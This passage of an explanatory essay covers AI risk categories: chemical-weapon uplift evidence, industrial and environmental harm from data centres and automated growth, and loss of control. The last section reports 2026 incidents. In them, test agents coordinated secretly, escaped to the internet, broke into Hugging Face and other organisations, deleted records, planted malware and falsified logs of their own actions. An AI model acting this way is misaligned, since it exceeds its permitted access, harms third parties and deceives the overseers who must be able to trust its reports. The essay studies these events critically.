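Each term is the chance of getting through that stage after passing the earlier ones. Suppose an attacker picks a known agent, so that design is certain, and has a 50 percent chance of understanding how to make it, a 10 percent chance of making it and a 20 percent chance of delivering it. His overall chance is 1 percent. Even an AI system that explained everything perfectly would raise it only to 2 percent. If the system also doubled his chance at the production stage, the total would be 4 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why people who agree about what information a model can provide can still disagree about the danger, because they disagree about which stage is the bottleneck. The formula also leaves out the number of attempts, which could grow if planning became easier.

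### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

The best-known experiment concerned only design. Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, a government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference on new technologies. The organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to find drugs, to talk about misuse. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* recounts how the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to try misusing their own software. The program normally uses animal toxicity data to avoid dangerous compounds. They made it favour molecules it predicted to be toxic instead, and directed it towards compounds similar to the nerve agent VX.

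An AI drug-discovery program redirected to look for toxic molecules proposed 40,000 candidates in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues wrote in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that many were predicted to be more toxic than VX, based on a calculated lethal dose in an animal. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a program but left the toxicity of the individual structures unknown.

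Many of the highest toxicity predictions were probably too high, because the top scores in a very large set include a disproportionate number of overestimates. A toxicity score also doesn't show whether a compound can be made or will stay stable in storage.

von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the whole fear unreasonable, given how many chemical warfare agents the world already has. This is a good answer where terrorists are concerned, because a group that can't make a known agent gains nothing from a list of unknown ones. It is weaker for a state with a working weapons programme, which might want an agent that inspectors would not recognise. The OPCW experts recommend using the same kind of software to map the compounds around known agents, so that inspectors learn about possible new threats before they meet one.

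### What limited Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years to work. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* describes how the sect opened its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and began with biological weapons. Members sprayed large amounts of botulinum toxin from trucks near American military bases and the Imperial Palace, but their production methods were so crude that the toxin was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died, but no people were hurt.

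The sect's chemical work went further. Its sarin, a nerve agent, killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. On 20 March 1995 the sect released sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999). The sarin was impure because the sect had made it in a hurry, and the method of release was crude. With a purer agent and a better method, far more of the injured would probably have died.

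Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of the sect that drew on interviews with its members. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe".

Aum had trained people, so a chatbot that explained chemistry would have added little. Its difficulties were in production and delivery. This supports the view that a lack of explanation is rarely the main obstacle, but only for groups like Aum. A group with no chemist would gain more from such a chatbot. Some of Aum's production problems were also of the kind that an experienced adviser helps to solve, so an AI system that could do the same might have helped even Aum. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* points out how few cases of this sort exist,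 and one sect's haste and errors are weak evidence of what the next group would do.

### Why policy joins chemistry to biology

The most lethal chemical attack on civilians in recent history killed up to about 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, and it required the Iraqi state's stockpile and air force. By comparison, the World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic was associated with 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 3,000 times the toll of Halabja and more than a million times that of the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo.

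The gap between chemical and biological weapons comes from how their harm grows. To double the casualties of a chemical attack, an attacker has to get roughly twice as much agent to people. If each person infected with a virus infects two others, one case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of transmission, with no further effort by the attacker. Immunity and public health measures slow this growth, and many pathogens spread poorly. Anthrax rarely passes between people, and botulinum toxin is a poison made by a bacterium. The harm from both grows more like that of chemical weapons, although the law treats them as biological.

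Governments have long grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as "CBRN" because the same emergency services and export controls deal with them. AI companies have other reasons to group chemistry with biology, since dangerous questions in both fields resemble legitimate ones from students and researchers, and the same filter can screen conversations for both.

Grouping chemical weapons with biological ones hides a difference in evidence as well as in scale. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* observes that the great majority of attention in the last two decades has gone to biology research and strong AI, and much less to chemistry. So a company's judgement about "chemical and biological" risk may rest mainly on tests in biology. The combined category also makes expert probabilities hard to interpret, because a forecast of deaths will mostly concern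 pandemics, while a forecast of the number of attacks could mostly concern chemical weapons.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The closest controlled evidence on uplift also comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. Participants received goals but no protocols, had to find the right materials in an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones, and worked without human help. The five tasks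 together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). This difference is well within chance, but with nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, they calculated that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

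They then pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that a novice with a language model was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the model could also have reduced the chance of success. Other results point towards a modest benefit. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the language-model group got that far, and 69 percent of that group grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the other group.

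Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer. By contrast, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested novices on a computer, access to language models raised their accuracy on written and coding problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Tests of what a model can answer may therefore be a poor guide to what its user can do in a laboratory.

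It is unclear how far this result applies to chemical weapons. The trial used models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not measure how hard it would be for a real attacker to obtain them. If Danzig is right that chemistry depends more on following instructions and less on feel, a text-based assistant might help more with chemistry than with biology. But where written instructions are enough, an attacker may be able to find them in a library, so the assistant might add little.

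### How developers judge their own models

Companies test for this danger before releasing a model and publish their conclusions in a system card, a document on the model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic uses two thresholds, each covering both chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models* defines CB-1 capabilities as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy a known weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now a barrier to such weapons.

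In its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. The general public gets the same model under the name Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards in biology and other high-risk fields. Anthropic also treats a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities, according to its summary of its tests. In June it had judged that the previous version, Sonnet 5, gave limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability.

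The upper threshold, CB-2, is harder to assess from outside. Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5, which *Claude Fable 5* reproduces, said the CB-2 verdict was much less clear than for earlier models and that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records a recent change in the threshold's wording. It used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires that a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it reads like a higher bar, and a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers might well have met the old description.

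The evidence behind the verdicts is also uneven. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the determination depends on labour-intensive evaluations. The automated evaluations in the September card all concern biology, so only the human-run ones bear directly on chemical weapons.

OpenAI's corresponding level is "High", which its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies to a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI first treated a product as High in this area in July 2025, as a precaution, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Because the baseline is 2021, OpenAI's measure reflects how far AI as a whole has changed the danger since chatbots became common.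 A model can therefore be High even if it adds nothing to what a rival's model already offers, though its uplift in the narrower sense used here, which counts only what a single release adds, would be zero.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by independent experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, says that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop such weapons. It adds that it is hard to tell how far material barriers still hold attackers back. Neither statement shows that novices can now develop these weapons. The developers' uncertainty is a reasonable ground for caution, but it stems partly from weak tests and not only from the models' capabilities.

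### Whether the information was already available

Many sceptics hold that models only repeat what anyone could find. Carlini cites a RAND finding that supports them, that models gave no advantage over the internet. The main result of Hong's trial also gives them some support. OpenAI made a similar argument in a case involving explosives. Las Vegas police said that a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT in his planning, and OpenAI answered that the replies contained information already public on the internet, along with warnings. If that is right, the case shows that attackers use chatbots, but not whether the soldier gained anything by doing so.

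An AI system can answer questions, which a document cannot. Someone relying on a document has to work out alone why an attempt failed, and the OPCW experts list the need for troubleshooting skill among the barriers that have kept chemical weapons out of most people's reach. An interactive system can suggest a cause from a description or photograph of what went wrong. It can also sort good sources from bad and adjust its explanation to what the user already knows. The OPCW report adds that newer AI agents can pursue a broad goal over long periods with little guidance.

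This reply is right about the difference in kind, but the difference matters only to the extent that the advice is accurate. In Hong's trial, participants could ask as many questions as they liked and send photographs, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The sceptics' evidence is out of date if models now diagnose failures more reliably than they did in mid-2025, as Anthropic's verdicts suggest. Repeating the trial with current models and a harmless chemistry task would do more to settle the matter than further argument about what is on the internet.

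The distinction also affects what a developer can usefully block. Refusing to guide someone through repeated failures withholds help that he can't easily get elsewhere, whereas refusing to state a fact found in any library protects nobody and frustrates chemistry students. A long series of troubleshooting questions also gives the developer a chance to notice the person asking. That chance disappears once anyone can download a sufficiently capable model, because no provider is watching the conversation when people run it on their own computers.

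## Industrial harm that AI speeds up

Mines, wells, factories and power plants already pollute air and water, emit greenhouse gases and use up land and materials. AI can increase this damage by adding demand for electricity and machines, and speed it up by making extraction and production cheaper. This can happen even when nobody intends harm and the AI works as intended, for example when a program helps an oil company find a new field.

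AI often increases industrial activity while reducing the damage per unit of activity, so people who agree that it makes industry more efficient can still disagree about whether it makes industry more harmful.

### Electricity, prices and water

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, up 17 percent from about 415 TWh in 2024. World electricity demand grew by only 3 percent in 2025, according to the agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand and almost the same as the 945 TWh it had projected in *Energy and AI* (2025). These totals include data centres that have little to do with AI. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres is growing faster, by 50 percent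 in 2025.

A share of 3 percent is small globally but can be large where data centres cluster. Paraskova (2026) reported in *Data centers drove half of U.S. power demand growth in 2025* that data centres accounted for half of the growth in American electricity demand that year. The IEA expects data centres to cause about 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, twice today's level but only about 2 percent of the electricity sector's emissions.

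Data centres can raise or lower power bills. Where supply is tight, a new one forces utilities to build plants and lines, which may raise bills. Bills may fall in a region with spare capacity, because a large, steady customer helps pay for equipment that already exists. Developers make an increase more likely when they ask for bigger grid connections than they need at the start, since utilities may then build for demand that arrives late.

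Water is harder to assess, partly because companies do not publish the necessary data, as the Oxford Internet Institute article noted. Even a global total would be a poor measure of harm, since taking a gallon from a dry river basin does more harm than taking one from a wet basin. Companies can also reduce the problem with ordinary engineering. Elon Musk's company xAI planned to spend $80 million on a water recycling plant at its first site in Memphis, Tennessee, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*.

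### The turbines at Southaven

The best-documented local case of air pollution involves the same company, now called SpaceXAI. Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so some developers generate their own power. SpaceXAI's second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, gets its electricity from gas turbines about 1.5 kilometres away, over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had 69 turbines by August 2026. Only 14 of them had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help to form ozone and fine particles.

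*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide from April to July 2026 with readings from the same days and hours in the two previous years. Relative to similar areas 10 to 20 kilometres away, nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometres of the turbines rose by 49 percent of the earlier average near the site. No other location among 656 in urban America had shown as unusual an increase in any year since 2020. The increase followed the wind and grew as more turbines arrived. Two older power plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it.

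About 116,000 people live in the affected area, two-thirds of them in Tennessee, and 76 percent are Black. The nearest recently active official nitrogen dioxide monitor is 25 kilometres away.

The satellites measured the increase, though they record all the nitrogen dioxide between the ground and the upper air, not the concentration people breathe. Every other figure relies on a model. Qiang and colleagues used turbine specifications and operating hours to estimate that the site emits 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. An air-quality model then gave an estimate of about 4.4 premature deaths a year from fine particles. The estimate rose to 8.5 when they used a more recent study of how particles affect mortality. Neither estimate includes deaths from ozone or from particles that the turbines emit directly.

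Gauld and colleagues estimated from the satellite images that the site emits 870 kilograms an hour. That is about 19 times what they would expect from the 41 permanent turbines that Mississippi has licensed there, all with SCR. It is also four times Qiang's figure, and would raise the 4.4 deaths to about 18 if deaths rise in proportion to emissions. Both estimates have some support. Gauld and colleagues calibrated their method on seven power plants that meter their own exhaust, while Qiang's emission rates match exhaust tests on two similar turbines elsewhere and fit the amount of gas that pipelines were scheduled to deliver. The site is certainly polluting, but nobody knows how much it emits to within a factor of four.

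The case also shows how harm can arise without anyone intending it. Over 30 years, SCR on a new turbine would prevent damage worth about 1.5 to 1.6 times its cost. But Mississippi classed these turbines as temporary, and over one short stay SCR costs more than the damage it prevents. It also costs more than it prevents if only damage inside Mississippi counts, because about 82 percent of the modelled deaths occur in other states. A regulator who considers only a single stay and in-state damage therefore has little reason to require SCR.

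The legality of the arrangement is still in dispute. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in 2025 that it needed no air permits because the turbines were "temporary" and "mobile", and still says they comply with state rules, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026. On 30 October, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction.

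Southaven is probably an extreme case. Qiang and colleagues cite 189 gigawatts of gas power in development to supply American data centres directly, but the IEA found that developers had cleared land or begun building for only about a fifth of such projects. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts to be running by 2030, and says most data centre operators prefer grid power.

### Cheaper oil and gas

Oil companies adopted advanced computing early. They owned 11 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2000 and 24 in 2024, according to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*. They now use AI to interpret underground surveys, simulate reservoirs, predict equipment failures and find leaks. In S&P Global's *Oil companies race for AI edge in upstream projects*, executives claim that AI already shortens exploration by weeks and saves billions of dollars.

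Oil Review Middle East's *Transforming oil and gas operations with AI* cites an IEA estimate that AI could lower the cost of a new deepwater project by up to 10 percent. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) cites an industry analysis estimating that AI could cut exploration and production costs by 10 to 20 percent. Both figures are projections rather than measured savings.

*Counting own goals* (Roussilhe, Dromard and Mitra, 2026) estimates how much digital technology the oil and gas industry buys. Using tables of trade between economic sectors, it finds that in 2022 oil and gas bought more than four times as much in digital goods and services as renewable and nuclear energy did. This figure covers far more than AI. The "digital" sector includes telephone services and even printing, because the tables do not separate them, and the data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The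 paper also finds that few of the technologies had matured. One review it cites lists only cloud computing, regulatory control and sensors on wellheads as mature in 2024, with deep learning still spreading. The industry is spending heavily on digital technology, but the extra oil that AI has produced so far may be modest.

Existing oil fields could yield between 470 billion and more than a trillion additional barrels, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate reported by AAPG, the petroleum geologists' association. The consultancy used an AI tool to calculate this, but the estimate includes the gains from better recovery methods of every kind, so it is not a forecast of how much oil AI will add.

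### When efficiency raises total use

Using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use, because the product becomes cheaper and people buy more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose a quarry uses 100 units of energy to produce 100 tonnes of stone, and AI reduces the energy needed per tonne by 20 percent. At the old output, the quarry would use 80 units. If lower prices raise sales to 110 tonnes, it uses 88, so the rebound cancels 8 of the 20 units saved. At 125 tonnes the whole saving is gone, and at 140 tonnes the quarry uses 112 units, 12 percent more than before.

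Sales will rise that much only if the price falls a lot or buyers respond strongly to a small cut. If energy makes up a quarter of the quarry's costs, a 20 percent saving on energy lowers the price by just 5 percent, and few customers would buy 40 percent more stone for that. A complete reversal is more likely when AI also saves labour and time. Those savings lower the price without reducing the energy used per tonne, so the extra sales increase energy use.

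Most of oil's emissions come from burning it, and a barrel releases the same amount when burned however efficiently it was extracted. AI therefore brings no large saving per barrel to offset extra sales, and any rise in world consumption adds to emissions. But consumption rises by less than production at the companies that use AI, because cheaper oil forces some higher-cost wells to close. If AI lets one company sell 100 more barrels and other producers sell 60 fewer, people burn 40 more. Two industry experts interviewed for *Expert Assessment* (2025) thought AI was more likely to increase oil and gas production than to reduce emissions. This is informed opinion from a very small sample, but it is consistent with the economic argument above.

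AI's own electricity use looks like a rebound too. The IEA reports that the energy needed for each AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025, so if the tenfold figure holds for the average task, they did about fifteen times as much work. Some of that work was new, such as generating video or running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than answering a simple text question. Some of the growth isn't rebound, because people would have used better models more even if the energy needed for each task had stayed the same.

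### Factories that build factories

A few percent more oil or electricity would matter much less than a large increase in how fast industry grows. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what would happen if AI could direct and eventually perform all physical work. They describe three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phone cameras and advising them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would double each worker's output, that better planning would triple the output of firms, and that former office workers would double the manual workforce. Together these would give a one-time gain of about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and networks of factories produce all the parts for more robots and factories. The third stage is nanotechnology,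 in which extremely small machines do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

The second stage has no natural stopping point before physical limits, so its speed matters most. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. First, American manufacturing produces goods each year worth roughly half as much as its buildings and machines, so it could reproduce itself in about two years, and better management by AI might shorten the time. Second, a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months, which they lengthen to about a year to allow for building new factories. By comparison, the last doubling of the world's robots took six years.

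They then expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. The growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, until that number doubled in days or weeks, about as fast as populations of fruit flies or rats. They put the number of humanoid robots built so far at under 100,000 and the most that the Earth could support at about 100 trillion, which is 30 doublings away. If every doubling took a year, reaching that limit would take 30 years. If the doubling time started at a year but halved after every five doublings, it would take about ten years, and if it halved after every three, about six.

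The forecast depends heavily on how fast costs fall, and the evidence for that is its weakest. Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable data for robots, so they borrow rates from other industries. They also admit that some other kind of equipment could improve more slowly and limit overall growth, much as shortages of gas turbines and memory chips now limit how fast companies can build data centres. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) summarises a later analysis by Damon Binder, which uses tables of what each industry buys from the others and also arrives at a doubling time of roughly a year. The person who shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Davidson and Hadshar's work has the same limitation.

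The limit that Davidson and Hadshar place on such growth also implies enormous environmental damage, though they are mostly interested in what the growth would mean for military power and for AI's ability to overthrow humanity. They assume that energy, rather than raw materials, will set the limit. At that limit, 100 trillion robots, more than 12,000 for every person alive, would use 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Solar panels that convert a fifth of the light into electricity would have to cover a quarter of the planet's surface, nearly as much as all its land. Other sources of energy would not remove the limit, because almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. If people generated much more energy than the Earth receives from the sun, the planet would become too hot to live on.

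Pollution could become intolerable long before that. When output doubles every year, damage per unit has to halve every year to keep total damage constant. Self-replicating space probes would also rely on machines that build more machines, but factories on Earth would operate where people live.

### Critch's machine economy

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that an automated economy could kill everyone even if AI systems followed instructions. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he divides industry into a "machine economy", which includes mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, and a "human economy", which includes farming, health care and education. Once AI can do all human work, the machine economy can supply and maintain itself without people as workers or customers. Its owners then lose a commercial reason to keep air,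 water and farmland fit for people. Machines can operate in conditions that would kill people, and humanity could die from pollution, resource loss, war or a combination of these.

Critch expects people to allow this because some are willing to see machines replace humanity. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimates that between 1 and 10 percent of AI developers are willing, and he thinks a minority of this size could gain power as the machine economy grew. He puts the probability of extinction by this route at 50 percent, on top of 35 percent for an early loss of control. These are his personal judgements and do not come from a model.

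In the comments on the copy of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that technology advanced enough to run a whole economy would probably destroy humanity in some quicker way first. Critch agreed that this holds for the next decade, but his scenario runs until 2050. The same critic asked how people could protect the industries that serve them after losing economic, political and military power. Critch answered that they could not, so they must keep some of that power. Probably the best objection came from another commenter, who argued that people who oppose human extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power. They would be more likely to fail because they did not see the danger than because they did not care.

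The Southaven case gives each side some support. Pollution crossed into a state that had no say in authorising the turbines, and the owners had no commercial reason to prevent it. This is a small-scale example of the mechanism Critch describes. But the residents' advocates could sue, and the judge let their case proceed. Critch's scenario requires courts and similar institutions to fail everywhere for many years, and one company's behaviour in one town is little evidence that they will.

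### What AI might save

AI can also reduce industrial harm by finding methane leaks, running factories with less waste and fitting more renewable power onto existing grids. The IEA models these savings in its Widespread Adoption Case, which includes only uses of AI that someone has already tried and assumes companies overcome most obstacles to adopting them widely. Converting its electricity figures to exajoules (EJ) makes the main effects comparable.

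| Effect of AI on energy use | Size | Year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for all data centres | 1.7 EJ (485 TWh) | 2025 | Estimate of actual use |
| Electricity for all data centres | 3.4 EJ (950 TWh) | 2030 | Projection |
| Extra demand because AI makes the economy grow | 1 to 4 percent of world energy demand | 2035 | Model |
| Savings from known uses of AI | Over 13 EJ, or 3 percent of world final energy use | 2035 | Model that assumes wide adoption |

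The savings are nearly four times as large as the electricity that data centres will need in 2030. If all the saved energy had come from natural gas, the savings would avoid roughly 730 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about twice what the IEA expects data centres to emit in 2035. But the IEA also expects AI-driven growth to add about as much demand as the savings remove, so by its own figures the two could cancel out. Roussilhe and colleagues also point out that the IEA's 2025 report counted the emissions AI could avoid but left out those it could add by raising oil and gas production.

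*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses a longer-range model and concludes that without stricter climate policy AI will add more emissions than it prevents. In the model, computing adds 40.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2100 and AI's wider effects on the economy add 21.2 billion, together more than the world's total emissions today. The computing figure is about 115 times the IEA's figure for data centres in 2035. Emissions would have to grow from the IEA's figure by 7.6 percent a year for 65 years to reach it. Data-centre electricity use is growing faster than that now, but few industries have kept up such a pace for so long, and nobody can know what power plants will burn in 2100. The IEA expects energy policy and technology to affect demand far more than AI-driven growth will.

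### Why neither camp claims it

This category should appeal to people who put present harms first, because the pollution at Southaven is happening now and satellites can detect it. But the turbines are ordinary gas turbines, and the law at issue applies to any power plant. Someone who cares mainly about air quality or the climate may reasonably see data centres as a new source of demand in an existing energy problem, and start with the 98 percent of power-sector emissions that have nothing to do with them. The harm is also spread thinly and accumulates over time, so even if Southaven's turbines caused 18 deaths a year, it would never meet California's threshold for a single incident.

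People who put catastrophe first have the opposite difficulty, because the only developments extreme enough to concern them are robot factories that double every year or so and an economy that no longer needs people, and neither exists. Nitrogen dioxide measurements from Memphis don't help them estimate how fast robots could build more robots.

The two ends of the category may also need different laws. Qiang and colleagues want emission standards that follow a turbine from site to site. SCR reduces nitrogen oxides about tenfold, so such a rule would remove most of the pollution at Southaven. But if output doubled every year, growth would cancel that improvement in a little over three years. A cap on total emissions would still work, but it would eventually limit growth too, and governments competing for military and economic advantage would have a strong reason to reject it.

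## Loss of control and the gradual weakening of institutions

Until 2026, evidence about loss of control came mainly from forecasts and laboratory tests. That year, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations while the agents' developers were testing them, so part of this long-range risk arrived early. A slower danger is that institutions decay while the AI systems they use mostly do as they are told. This would involve a longer chain of causes, and there is much less direct evidence for it.

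### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It gave them tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they left messages for one another on an internal service, reached the internet and began breaking into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links this partly to the difficulty of the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the break-in were among those 198.

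The main target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main message board, and that about 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, took part in the investigation.

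Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging platform, and copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no sign that the intruders had tampered with public models or datasets, though the company was still checking whether they had reached customer data. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

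According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The simplest explanation, which Stuart Russell gave at a conference in November, is that they went to steal the answers, but they had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board. In their messages they assumed that the program would also check whether they had obtained the flags honestly. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

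Neither explanation requires the agents to have wanted freedom or power. Some did begin collecting access and login details because these might help the group, even when they didn't help with the agent's own task. Others left, writing that the break-in was unethical. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its assignment, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

METR's account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI tools, which they say are often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

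Whether OpenAI lost control depends on what it could have done if it had known more. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security incident in July did not understand the significance of these findings. They rebuilt the affected service, and agents regained internet access the day the rebuilt service started running. After monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test runs, and it describes no agent that kept going afterwards. OpenAI could therefore stop the agents once it understood what they were doing, but it took about eight weeks from the first warning to reach that understanding.

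Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Russell as saying that such events are already happening. It also reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The July agents fit the "direct" and "constrain" parts of this definition more clearly than the "stop" part.

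### How many incidents there were

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. It had connected its tests to the internet by mistake, so part of the failure was human. One model reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported two further disclosures on a single day in August. One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website.

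OpenAI apologised to Australia in September after its agents entered four government websites, one of which held statistics on the public health insurance scheme. In October India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that agents from several companies had read business records, personal data and confidential material at Indian organisations. None of those organisations had noticed, according to The Indian Express' *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms*. CERT-In learned of the intrusions because the AI companies reported them voluntarily, and iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* points out that governments now rely on such disclosures.

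The total number of loss-of-control incidents is unclear. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 a day in the month to 7 August, or roughly 340 in all. Manifold Security, a security company, lists only 59 public cases over about 15 months in which an agent took harmful actions that its operator did not intend. That is around four a month, so the two organisations must be counting very different things. The median delay between an incident's first action and its disclosure was 70 days in Manifold's data, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, and only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

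Outside investigators also depend on the companies. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

People can also blame AI for failures it didn't cause. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator had outages in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that a superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators and the companies traced the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

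Of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions, *capabilities* changed most after the incidents, because existing models can now carry out a break-in with hundreds of cooperating agents. *Certainty* also increased, because investigators can read what the agents wrote to one another, but only for episodes of about this size. July's events are much weaker evidence about an AI system that nobody can ever switch off. *Extremity* did not change. The published accounts describe no deaths or injuries and nothing close to a billion dollars of damage, so the incidents are far below California's threshold for a catastrophe, and the worst imaginable outcome is as bad as it was before July.

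### Software that copies itself

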